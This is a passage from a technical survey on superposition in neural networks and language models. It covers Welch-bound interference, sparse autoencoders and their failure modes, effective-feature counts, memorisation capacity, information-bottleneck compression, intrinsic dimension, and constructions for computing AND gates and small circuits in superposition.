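ignoring the sign. This is the **Welch bound**. For three directions in a plane it gives √(1/4) = 1/2, so the triangle is the best possible arrangement. For 100,000 directions in a layer of width 4,096, it gives 0.0153. For a million directions it gives 0.0156, and it never exceeds 1/√4,096 = 1/64 however many there are. Extra features therefore hardly raise the minimum overlap in a wide layer. The bound doesn't guarantee that an arrangement this good exists. Random directions come fairly close, because their typical overlap is also about 1/64, although the worst pairs overlap considerably more.

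Small overlaps can still add up when many features are active. Suppose 100 other features are active with the value 1, and each has an overlap of size 1/64 with the feature being read. If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels, and the total is typically about √100/64, or 0.16. A threshold can separate that from a genuine value of 1. If all the signs agree, the total is 100/64, or 1.56, larger than the genuine value. The width a network needs depends on whether the decoder has to work in this worst case.

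### The width that different decoders need

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same. A layer represents features linearly if its activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, as assumed so far. The features are linearly accessible if a linear readout can also recover the weights. Linear accessibility is the stronger condition and requires more dimensions.

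Suppose a fixed linear readout must recover every feature to within an error ε, for every combination of at most *k* active features with values between −1 and 1. If it reads each feature along that feature's own direction, the interference can be as large as *k* times the largest overlap between directions. When the number of features *d* is much larger than the number of dimensions *m*, the largest overlap is at least about 1/√*m*, so keeping the interference below ε requires about *k*²/ε² dimensions. With 100,000 features, 100 of them active, and an allowed error of 0.5, every overlap must be at most 0.005, and the Welch bound then requires about 28,600 dimensions.

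Garg and colleagues prove that a readout with separately chosen directions can't do much better, at least when *k* is no larger than about log *d*, because the width still has to grow almost as fast as *k*². For a fixed number of active features, however, the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of *d*. A layer can therefore store exponentially many linearly readable features as long as few are active at once.

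This result differs from the example of French and dogs, where a linear readout gained nothing from sharing, because the two use different measures of error. A feature that is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.001. A readout that is always off by 0.1 has an average squared error of 0.01, ten times that variance, so it scores worse than guessing the average, but it still tells a value of 1 from a value of 0 every time.

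**Compressed sensing**, a field of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements, offers decoders that need less width. One of them, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values from all the lists that would produce the observed activation vector. This favours lists in which most values are zero. If the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, basis pursuit exactly recovers every combination of *k* active features with a width of about a constant times *k* log(*d*/*k*).

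For 100 active features out of 100,000, *k* log(*d*/*k*) is about 690. Doubling the number of active features multiplies this by about 1.8, but multiplies *k*² by 4. The directions must work for sums of features as well as for pairs. The triangle's three directions are as far apart as possible, but basis pursuit can't recover three equally active features from them.

A network's next layer can't easily run such a search, because it applies a linear map and then a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU. Shi and colleagues cite an argument by Rajamanoharan and colleagues that a network might be unable to use features that only a search can recover, but this remains untested. The networks of Guo and colleagues also used a plain ReLU, and their critical width followed *k* log(*d*/*k*). This is consistent with the *k*² result, because those networks minimised their average error and so could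 make mistakes on unlucky combinations, and because the ReLU removed much of the interference. A layer's capacity therefore depends on the decoder, how many features are active and which errors are acceptable.

### Polysemantic neurons

Researchers first proposed superposition to explain **polysemantic neurons**, which respond to several unrelated features. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an online forum post, mentions neurons in image models that respond to both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short descriptions of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. The descriptions accounted for more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 neurons, fewer than 2 percent.

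If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also do this when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. In the layer of width 2 described at the start, both neurons responded to French and to dogs, although the directions for the two features were at right angles. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron. This isn't superposition, because the features don't overlap.

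Training can also produce polysemantic neurons when a network has at least as many neurons as features. In experiments by Lecomte and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, the random starting weights sometimes led several features to share a neuron, even though this added no capacity. Noise or a penalty that favoured sparse activity could then keep those features on the same neuron.

Some calculations mix their inputs by nature. The product of two numbers satisfies

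*xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²) / 4,

so a small network can multiply by approximating the two squares and subtracting. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* shows a network with four neurons that learned roughly this method. Someone who tested its neurons by varying *x* and *y* separately would find that they respond to both, although there are only two quantities to represent. The post's author has no demonstration of such cases in real models, and thinks that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemantic neurons people observe.

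Even the observation that a neuron responds to a pattern needs a control. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons of BERT, another early language model. They found patterns in 80 percent of the sets, compared with 82 percent for random directions in the same layer and 14 percent for randomly chosen sentences. Almost any direction therefore seems meaningful if one looks only at the examples that activate it most strongly. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each of the possible causes contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

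### Estimating the features of a language model

Researchers choose the features in a toy model and can look up their directions in *W*, but in a language model they know neither the features nor the directions. Gurnee and colleagues found some indirect evidence of superposition when they studied how small language models recognise compound words. Individual neurons in the early layers responded to a compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. Superposition would produce this pattern, but the researchers didn't try to show that features outnumbered neurons.

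The usual tool for finding features without naming them first is the **sparse autoencoder**. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector in two steps. It first applies a linear map and a ReLU to produce a long list of numbers, usually many times longer than the width of the layer. Shi and colleagues call these numbers latents, to avoid assuming that they are features. It then rebuilds the activation vector by adding up one learned direction per latent, each multiplied by the latent's value. Training minimises

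squared error of the rebuilt vector + λ × sum of the latents' values,

with the directions scaled to length 1. The penalty, whose strength is λ, pushes most latents to zero on any one input. The full set of directions is the dictionary.

In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructed vectors explained at least 65 percent of the variance. About 2 percent of the latents in the smallest autoencoder and 65 percent in the largest were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the largest had about 12 million in use.

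These figures are not counts of the model's features, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary and the penalty can reward a dictionary for splitting one feature into many. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a dictionary of 1,000 random directions had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two. The Gemma Scope paper, which presents a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, likewise warns that 30 million latents would not show that a model has 30 million features.

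*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a possible criterion for the right dictionary size. It assumes that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most *K* directions from a suitable dictionary. Any dictionary with even one direction fewer must then use twice as many directions for some input. Shrinking the true dictionary would therefore sharply increase the number of directions needed for some input, whereas removing a redundant entry would not. The theorem requires exact sums, but the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained.

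### How the estimates fail

The penalty can also cause a latent to be inactive when it should be active. Suppose a layer has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short", with directions at right angles. An accurate dictionary would activate two latents on "short", each with value 1, for a total penalty of 2. A dictionary with a lower penalty adds the S direction to the "short" direction and leaves the S latent inactive on that word. The combined direction has length √2 before it is scaled to length 1, so its latent needs the value √2 on "short". This dictionary still reconstructs the vector exactly, but the penalty is only about 1.4.

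This failure is called absorption. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma 2, where a latent that detected most words beginning with S did not activate on "short". When the researchers switched off a separate latent for "short", the model became much less likely to name the correct first letter. A newer design, in which the first part of the dictionary must also rebuild the vector by itself, reduced the rate of absorption on a spelling test from 0.49 to 0.05. Because absorption can happen even when features are at right angles, it is a fault of the tool and not evidence about whether the model uses superposition.

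Standard tests don't always show whether a dictionary has learned anything about the model. The survey reports that Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders whose directions stayed at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on a test of how well a latent's written description predicts when it is active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The scores were also close on a test that used single latents to detect named concepts. On a more demanding test, in which researchers tried to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task by editing a few latents, random directions did much worse than trained ones. Learned directions therefore carry some information about the model, but convincing labels are poor evidence that they do.

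Assuming that each feature is a single direction causes other problems. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions, and the months likewise. In two of the models, changing an activation's position in the circle's plane changed the answers to questions about which day or month comes a given time after another. However, Prieto and colleagues produced a similar circle by squeezing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a narrow layer. The circle of months could therefore be twelve features sharing two dimensions, which would be superposition, or one two-dimensional feature, which would not. As Shi and colleagues note, the question remains open. A sparse autoencoder doesn't answer it, because the autoencoder can cover a curve with many directions that each respond to a small part of the curve.

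Some of what a layer contains may not be sparse. For one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Engels and colleagues extrapolated that even an unlimited dictionary would leave about 19 percent of the variance unexplained. They suggest that part of this remainder is dense, meaning active on most inputs. If so, the favourable widths from compressed sensing apply at most to the sparse part of the layer.

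## What superposition compresses, and other ways a network compresses

Superposition reduces the number of dimensions a network needs to represent its features, while the compression hypothesis concerns the number of bits needed to encode text. A network can also compress in other ways, such as discarding information or learning one rule that covers many cases, and some of these affect the text's code length more directly than superposition does.

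### Text, weights and activation vectors

"Compression" can mean compressing the text, the weights or the activation vectors. The table gives the rough size of each for a model with 7 billion parameters and layers of width 4,096, trained on 2 trillion tokens. The sizes are based on two bytes per weight and per activation vector entry.

| Object | Size | Ways to make it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 8 terabytes | Predict each token better |
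| Weights | 14 gigabytes | Use fewer weights, or fewer bits for each |
| One activation vector | 8 kilobytes | Use fewer dimensions, or fewer bits for each |

A change can shrink one of these and enlarge another. Storing each weight with half as many bits makes the model smaller but usually makes its predictions slightly worse, so the code for the text gets longer. Widening the layers adds weights and lengthens the activation vectors but usually improves the predictions, so the code gets shorter. Superposition directly affects only the number of dimensions a layer needs for a given set of features.

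### Counting distinguishable states

A dimension has no fixed size in bits. With unlimited precision, a single neuron could hold any amount of information. For example, alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 stores both values in the number 0.1324, and the same method works for a thousand values.

Shi and colleagues therefore fix a precision before they count. Suppose each coordinate of an activation vector lies between −*R* and *R*, and two values are distinguishable only if they differ by at least δ. Each coordinate then has at most 1 + 2*R*/δ distinguishable values, so a layer of width *m* has at most

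(1 + 2*R*/δ)^*m*

distinguishable states. In bits, this is *m* log₂(1 + 2*R*/δ). If *R* is 1.5 and δ is 0.2, each coordinate has 16 possible values and holds 4 bits.

Feature directions determine which combination of features produces which state, but they don't appear in this formula because rearranging them can't create more states. If there are more combinations than states, some combinations must share a state, and no decoder can distinguish them. This is why "neither" and "both" shared the value 0 in the earlier example of French and dogs.

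Superposition can still make better use of the states a layer has. When each of the two features is active on 5 percent of inputs, their combined entropy is 0.57 bits. A neuron that represents only French uses the values 0 and 1 and carries 0.29 bits. When both features share the neuron, it also uses −1 and carries 0.55 bits. The neuron could already take the value −1, so superposition used its spare capacity.

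### Fifty active features out of 100,000

Sparse features can leave a lot of capacity unused. Suppose a layer has 100,000 yes-or-no features, and exactly 50 of them are active on each input. Listing the active features by number would take 17 bits for each active feature, or 850 bits in total. But the order of the list carries no information, and there are about 2⁶¹⁶ ways to choose 50 features from 100,000, so a better code needs only about 616 bits.

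A layer with 1,000 coordinates at 4 bits each can hold 4,000 bits, more than six times the 616 bits this requires. Adding a 4-bit strength for each active feature would raise the total to only 816 bits. Counting bits alone, 154 coordinates would be enough for the 616 bits.

But a code that compact would assign sets of features to states more or less arbitrarily, and the next layer would need something like an enormous lookup table to read it. A layer that reads features with weighted sums needs directions that overlap very little, which takes many more dimensions. Suppose that the directions are random, that every active feature has the value 1, and that any feature with a reading above 1/2 counts as active. The interference in each reading is then typically about √(50/*m*), which leads to these approximate results:

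| Width | Capacity at 4 bits per coordinate | Typical interference | Inactive features that count as active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 | 616 bits | 0.57 | 19,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 bits | 0.22 | 1,300 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 bits | 0.11 | Fewer than 1 |

This simple readout therefore needs about 4,000 dimensions, with a capacity of 16,000 bits, to recover 616 bits of information. Better directions or a better decoder would reduce the width, but the layer would still be limited by its number of dimensions and how easily they can be read, rather than by its capacity in bits. In this example, superposition uses far more bits than the information requires in order to keep the features readable.

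Reading the features also takes parameters. Shi and colleagues point out that an explicit linear readout stores *m* numbers for each of the *d* features. With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 features, that is 100 million parameters, or 200 megabytes at two bytes each, to read an activation vector that takes up 500 bytes at 4 bits per coordinate. A network can avoid many of these parameters if its next layer needs only a few features or combinations of features. The overall saving from a narrow layer therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

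### Effective features

In a real network, researchers don't know how many features there are. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, by Leonard Bereska and colleagues, proposes a way to estimate the degree of superposition anyway. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, run many inputs through it and add up the activation of each latent. The share of the total that belongs to latent *i* is *p*ᵢ. They then calculate

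*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ and *F* = *e*^*H*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. *F* is the number of **effective features**. If 100 latents have equal shares, *F* is 100. If three latents have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, *F* is about 2.8, because the weaker ones count for less. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons, *N*, gives the degree of superposition. By this measure, a layer with twice as many effective features as neurons has a superposition of 2.

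To test the method, the researchers trained 100 toy models of the kind described earlier, each with 20 features and 5 neurons, and varied the sparsity. They calculated the degree of superposition directly from each model's weights, then estimated it again from a sparse autoencoder without using those weights. The two results had a correlation of 0.94. The method therefore ranks toy models well, but its counts could still be wrong, because the correlation would be just as high if every count were double the true value.

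The counts also depend on how researchers train the autoencoder. In one experiment, *F* levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, it kept rising because the autoencoder split features into ever smaller pieces. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model of width 512, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features and a figure caption gives 10,000. Both are far above the width, but the discrepancy is another reason not to rely on exact counts.

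Bereska and colleagues interpret *F* as a lossless limit, the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. They derive this from Shannon's source coding theorem. But that theorem gives the minimum average number of bits per symbol for a source that sends one symbol at a time, and the shares *p*ᵢ aren't the probabilities of such symbols, since many latents can be active at once. Also, *e*^*H* is a number of equally likely symbols, not neurons. For a source with 16 equally likely symbols, *e*^*H* is 16, but one neuron with 16 distinguishable values could transmit them.

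*F* can be too high or too low. If two features always have the same value, *F* is 2, but one neuron can carry both without loss. If three independent features have shares of 98, 1 and 1 percent, *F* is only about 1.1, but reading all three by weighted sums without interference takes three dimensions. The paper states that the measure assumes independent features, and it recommends comparing networks rather than trusting absolute counts. A ratio of 1 therefore doesn't reliably mark where superposition begins, although changes in the ratio can still be informative.

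### When superposition is absent or falls

The clearest case without superposition comes from two simple tasks, reversing and sorting short sequences of numbers. Bereska and colleagues started with networks whose weights a compiler had generated from ordinary programs. The reversing network had 45 dimensions, but its *F* was only about 12. They then compressed the activation vectors into fewer and fewer dimensions. The network kept working until the width approached 12, then *F* fell with the width and the network eventually failed. The sorting network, with an *F* of about 10, behaved the same way, and so did networks trained from scratch.

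The failures are stronger evidence than the ratio, because they don't depend on interpreting *F* as a lossless limit. The researchers think superposition didn't develop because the features weren't sparse, since these tasks use much the same features on every input. The experiment also shows that a network can lose nearly three quarters of its dimensions without superposition, by removing redundant ones.

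Another experiment concerned **grokking**, in which a network first fits its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to answer new ones correctly. The researchers trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 53, that is, to find the remainder when their sum is divided by 53. They used 40 percent of the 2,809 possible pairs for training. When the network began to generalise, its number of effective features fell sharply. The researchers suggest that the network first stored separate answers in many overlapping features, then replaced those features with a compact method of calculation.

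If so, superposition decreased just as the network became more capable. That contradicts the simplest version of the proposed link, in which more superposition always means better compression and more ability. However, the paper reports only one random seed for this experiment. In another experiment, the researchers switched off randomly chosen neurons during training, a technique called dropout. Higher dropout rates reduced the number of effective features by up to half and also lowered accuracy. So a fall in *F* doesn't by itself show whether a network has improved.

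### How many bits the weights can store

The grokking experiment suggests that a network can either store separate answers or learn a rule. Researchers can measure how much it can store by training it on random data. Since random data have no patterns, a network can encode a random string in fewer bits than its entropy only by memorising some of it. If a string has an entropy of 704 bits and the trained network encodes it in 100, the network has memorised 604 bits. Researchers add up the memorised bits over all the training strings and enlarge the dataset until the total stops growing.

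*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data in this way and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the GPT family. Their models had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter by training models on invented facts.

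Other experiments have produced different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained transformers to memorise random labels and found a capacity of about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. An adapter for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 stored at least 2 bits per parameter. The true capacity may be higher, because training was short and the method ignored strings that the adapter had only partly learned. So the figure depends on the network, the data and the training.

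The adapter experiment also shows why researchers have to separate memorisation from other learning. Training on random strings reduced the code length of *new* random strings from 1,068 to about 840 bits for a smaller Qwen model. Since the adapter had never encountered these strings, the reduction came from learning the overall statistics of random tokens, which differ from those of ordinary text. Only savings below 704 bits therefore counted as memorisation.

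These capacities are small compared with the training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can memorise about 3.2 gigabytes. In the earlier example, the code for such a model's training text was 750 gigabytes, more than 200 times as much. Premise 3, that a model of limited size must compress what it represents, is therefore plausible when "size" means the number of weights and what the model represents is measured in bits. But superposition is a way of arranging features in a layer's activation vectors, and the measurements of bits per parameter don't show whether the networks used it to store what they memorised.

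### Replacing cases with rules

A network can get around a limited memory by learning rules. In the grokking experiment, the training set had about 1,124 answers, each a number from 0 to 52. Storing them separately takes log₂ 53, or about 5.7, bits per answer, for a total of about 6,400 bits. The rule for adding modulo 53 fits in a single line of code, and it also gives the answers to the 1,685 pairs outside the training set.

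Morris and colleagues describe a similar change in language models as the amount of training data increases. The models memorised until they reached their capacity. With more data than that, they began to generalise and memorised less of their training data. The researchers also call this transition "grokking".

Rules affect text compression more directly than superposition does. A rule of grammar saves bits even on new sentences, while memorising a sentence helps only if it recurs. In a prequential code, where each piece of text is new to the model, nearly all the savings come from patterns that extend beyond earlier examples. A network might use superposition to carry out its rules, but learning a rule doesn't require it.

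Addition is unusually easy to compress, though, because one rule gives every answer. Language also includes names, dates and irregular verbs that no rule can predict. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. If superposition helps a network keep many rarely used facts available, it may matter more for language than the addition experiment suggests.

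### Discarding information

A network can also compress its input by leaving out whatever doesn't help with prediction. Suppose the next word must be "is" or "are", and the previous word is "cat", "dog", "cats" or "dogs", all equally likely. Representing the exact word takes 2 bits, but representing only whether it is plural takes 1 bit and predicts the next word equally well.

The **information bottleneck** is a mathematical description of this trade-off. Let *X* be the input, *Y* the output to predict and *Z* the network's internal representation. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*) is the number of bits that knowing *Z* saves, on average, when encoding *X*. The best representation is the one that minimises

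*I*(*X*;*Z*) − β *I*(*Y*;*Z*),

where β sets the value of predicting the output compared with the cost of keeping information about the input. For the exact word, *I*(*X*;*Z*) is 2 bits and *I*(*Y*;*Z*) is 1 bit. For the plural alone, both are 1 bit.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a language model is mainly compression of this kind. The paper calls *I*(*X*;*Z*) complexity and *I*(*Y*;*Z*) expressivity, and measures how close a model is to optimal compression by dividing expressivity by complexity. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 for the exact word and 1 for the plural.

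To estimate these quantities, the researchers scaled each activation vector to length 1 and measured how closely it aligned with each of a set of random directions. They calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution for all inputs together, then for inputs with the same token or short sequence of tokens. The difference indicates how much the representation depends on those tokens. Because of the scaling, the estimate leaves out any information in the vectors' lengths.

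The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo2, a family of models with published training checkpoints, went through two phases during training. Expressivity rose first. Once the loss began to level off, complexity fell while expressivity stayed roughly constant. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from optimal compression, even though it had less room for information.

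The researchers also compared these measures with the average score on six benchmarks for 47 models from six families. The correlation was −0.38 for complexity, 0.08 for expressivity and 0.52 for their ratio, so models that kept less information about individual tokens tended to do somewhat better. The amount of information about which answers people prefer correlated more strongly with scores, at 0.76. Huang and colleagues found a still stronger correlation, −0.93, between bits per character and benchmark scores, but they used different models and benchmarks.

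The word "optimal" also needs some caution, because Conklin and colleagues compare models with a simple upper limit, where expressivity equals complexity, and note that the best achievable compression may fall short of it. Their estimates depend on the sample of text, and methods of this kind usually underestimate entropy. They also acknowledge earlier doubts about the theory. Saxe and colleagues found that the second phase can depend on the network's type of nonlinearity, and Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks can generalise without that phase.

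Even if the account is right, it describes something different from superposition, which lets a layer represent more features rather than leaving it with fewer to represent. A network may well discard the information it doesn't need and represent the rest in superposition. But a layer whose features were all at right angles could also reach a ratio of 1, so Conklin and colleagues' results aren't evidence for superposition.

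### Low intrinsic dimension

Activation vectors may also vary in far fewer independent ways than they have coordinates. The position of a bead on a curved wire has three coordinates, but one number, the bead's distance along the wire, determines all three. The number of independent ways in which a set of points varies is its **intrinsic dimension**.

Intrinsic dimension is one of the few measured connections between dimensions and bits. In *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) estimated it for three of Meta's openly available OPT models on more than two dozen sets of text. They took the activation vector of the last token in each sequence and used the distances between neighbouring vectors to estimate how many dimensions the vectors filled. The models had widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, but the intrinsic dimension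 was usually in the tens for all three.

Datasets with higher perplexity, which take more bits per token to encode, tended to have a higher intrinsic dimension. The correlation was 0.66 for the smallest model, 0.49 for the middle one and 0.51 for the largest. Scrambling the words of a text raised both. The models also adapted more easily to datasets with a low intrinsic dimension, reaching a lower perplexity on them after fine-tuning.

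These correlations compare datasets within one model, so they show that text a model predicts well tends to take up fewer dimensions, but not that a model whose activations take up fewer dimensions compresses text better. Larger models generally predict text better, but the intrinsic dimension in this study stayed about the same or rose slightly with size. The estimates also depend on the method. Of the 12 that Cheng and colleagues tried, three gave no sensible results, and the others sometimes gave conflicting estimates for the same data. Datasets with larger vocabularies also had higher intrinsic dimensions without having higher perplexities, so the two kinds of compression don't always vary together.

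A layer can have a low intrinsic dimension with or without superposition. Suppose 50 of 100,000 features are active on one input. Small changes in their strengths can move the activation vector in at most 50 independent directions. Another input, with a different 50 active features, allows movement in different directions. Methods that look at neighbouring vectors could therefore find an intrinsic dimension of about 50, even if the vectors as a whole span every dimension of the layer. Activations that depend on about 50 smoothly varying quantities could give the same estimate without any superposition.

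### Summary variables

This ambiguity leads to a more basic objection. The 1,000 numbers in an activation vector of width 1,000 describe it completely, and one could regard them as the network's summary of its input. Describing the same vector as a combination of 100,000 sparse features adds no information, so a sceptic may ask what the longer description explains.

The total on a supermarket receipt is a summary variable. If the shop sells 100,000 products, the total is a sum of 100,000 features in one dimension, each weighted by the product's price. It compresses by discarding information, which is fine if the only task is to charge the customer. This isn't superposition, because nobody can work out from the total which products are in the basket.

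In superposition, by contrast, some decoder can recover the individual features. This only partly answers the objection, because it shows that someone studying the network could read the features but doesn't show that the network uses them. If the later layers use only a few weighted sums of the features, the summary variables may explain the network's behaviour just as well and more simply.

Individual features matter when the task depends on how they combine. A shop that gives a discount for buying bread and cheese together needs to know whether both are in the basket, which it can't work out from the total price. Superposition may be little more than a way to store a lookup table unless a network can perform many such operations on features that share dimensions. If it can, a description in terms of summary variables would miss much of what the network does.

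## Whether a network can compute in superposition

Language models often have to detect combinations of features. For example, the next word may depend on whether a passage is in French and mentions a dog. If a network could only store features in superposition and read them back, it would need a separate neuron for every combination. Under the proposed link, superposition makes models capable, so networks must also be able to derive new features from the ones they store without a separate neuron for each combination.

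**Computation in superposition** means evaluating more functions of sparse inputs than a layer has neurons. The functions have to be nonlinear, since a network can calculate weighted sums without any neurons. In an early example by Elhage and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, a small network had to output the absolute value of each input. This normally takes two neurons per input, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). When the inputs were sparse, a network with fewer neurons than inputs learned to share neurons between inputs. If one input wrongly raised another input's output, a different neuron pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU set it to zero.

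### Many AND gates on few neurons

If features *x* and *y* are each either 0 or 1, ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so one neuron can compute their AND. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so computing the AND of every pair this way would take 499,500 neurons. Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni found a way to do it with far fewer, which *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) develops in detail.

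Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of two features, one averages the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each connects to any given feature with probability 1/10. Two features, such as "bread" and "cheese", then share about 100 neurons. The table shows what those neurons output.

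| Active features | Output of the 100 neurons | Average | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread, cheese | All 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bread | All 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bread, milk | About 10 output 1, the rest 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bread, cheese, milk | About 10 output 2, the rest 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Milk, eggs | About one outputs 1, the rest 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The errors come from other active features that connect to the same neurons. When bread is active and cheese isn't, each further active feature adds about 0.1 to the average. With five of them the average reaches about 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 no longer separates right from wrong answers. Giving each neuron fewer connections would reduce the error, but bread and cheese would then share fewer neurons, and an average over a handful of neurons is unreliable. In a wider layer, each neuron can have fewer connections while bread and cheese still share enough neurons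 for a reliable average.

For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needs to grow only as the eighth power of log *d*. That is still fast enough that the result mainly concerns enormous networks. For a million features, Shi and colleagues put (log₂ *d*)⁸ at about 25 billion, which is only a twentieth of the number of pairs but far more neurons than any layer has.

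The construction as described gives every feature its own input. If the features arrive in superposition, the layer must also separate them, and its width has to grow roughly as √*d*. Errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. According to their proof sketch, a network of width *m* can then imitate a logic circuit with about *m*^1.5 gates per layer.

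### Representing outputs and computing them

A layer can represent the answers to many ANDs in far fewer dimensions than a network needs to compute them. Suppose there are *d*′ yes-or-no outputs, with only a few active at once. As with stored features, representing them takes a width on the order of log *d*′. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing them can take a width of at least the order of √(*d*′ log *d*′).

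The proof counts the tasks that a single network design must be able to perform when given suitable parameters. One family of tasks consists of the same *d*′ ANDs in every possible order. Three outputs have six orders, so the parameters need at least log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits to specify one. For a million outputs, they need about 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that is nearly 1.2 million weights, enough to fill a square matrix about 1,075 wide, whereas log₂ of a million is only about 20.

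The width follows from the number of bits only if the network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision per weight. The result also allows errors on up to nearly half of the inputs, as long as each test input makes one of the ANDs true. Without that condition, a network that always output 0 could be right most of the time.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit, with a width of order √*d*′ log *d*′. For features that appear in few ANDs, they give each AND its own random set of neurons and send both of its inputs there. Rounding then removes the errors completely, so these layers can be stacked without errors accumulating. However, the basic version allows only two active features. For *k* active features, the width grows by a factor of about *k* × 2^*k* × log *d*. The *k* × 2^*k* part alone is 8 for two active features and 10,240 for ten, so the width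 makes the construction impractical for a layer with a hundred.

The all-pairs construction computes about *d*²/2 outputs with a width of roughly √*d*, although the lower limit on width for that many outputs is more than *d*/√2. As Shi and colleagues explain, the results don't conflict because they concern different problems. "Compute every pairwise AND" is a single task, so the parameters don't have to specify which task to perform. The all-pairs result also leaves out the weights that read out each answer, and the comparison has to include them.

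*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a vector must be for threshold neurons to read pairwise ANDs directly from features stored along random directions. For 100,000 features with 100 active, its approximate formulas give 19,000 to 26,000 dimensions, depending on where the threshold lies and which errors are acceptable. That width is enough for all 5 billion pairs. Although the features are stored in superposition, the layer that reads them needs a separate neuron for each pair.

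Under Adler and Shavit's assumptions, a network of width *m* can compute at most about *m*²/log *m* outputs, so doubling the width allows almost four times as many. Since a layer of width *m* has about *m*² weights, the number of weights is a better guide than the number of neurons to how much a network can compute.

Adler and Shavit regard this as a limit on how far engineers can shrink a model by deleting weights or by training a smaller model to imitate it. Shi and colleagues point out that this would first require showing that the model's task meets the theorem's assumptions. A language model has to perform one function well, and that function may have a much shorter description than a typical member of a family of functions. For example, one line of code can describe the AND of every pair of inputs.

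### Fitting small networks into a large one

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea from AND gates to whole neural networks. They asked how many small networks, each with its own task, one large network can imitate if only a few of the tasks come up at a time. They concluded that this depends on the small networks' total number of parameters, not neurons.

Suppose each small network has layers with 10 neurons and 10 input dimensions, and therefore 100 weights per layer. The large network has 10,000 neurons and 10,000 input dimensions, or 100 million weights per layer. If every small neuron had a large neuron to itself, 1,000 small networks would fit. In superposition, with 10 tasks active at once, the number is about

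100,000,000 / (10 × 100) = 100,000,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The small networks have a million neurons per layer between them, a hundred times as many as the large network. Doubling the number of weights in each small network would halve the number that fit.

The construction copies each neuron of a small network onto several randomly chosen neurons of the large one and averages them to recover its value. The average stays accurate if only a few of those neurons are in use for another task. The small networks also share the dimensions that carry data between layers, so each picks up some noise from the others. They must therefore tolerate small errors.

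The original calculation contained a mistake. *Circuits in Superposition 2* reports that errors in the first construction grow too much over several layers, and presents a modified version that fixes this. According to an August 2025 note on the original post, the mistake hardly affects the main conclusions. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with hand-coded networks that rotate pairs of numbers. According to a comment under that post, the corrected version works within certain limits, but these leave little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

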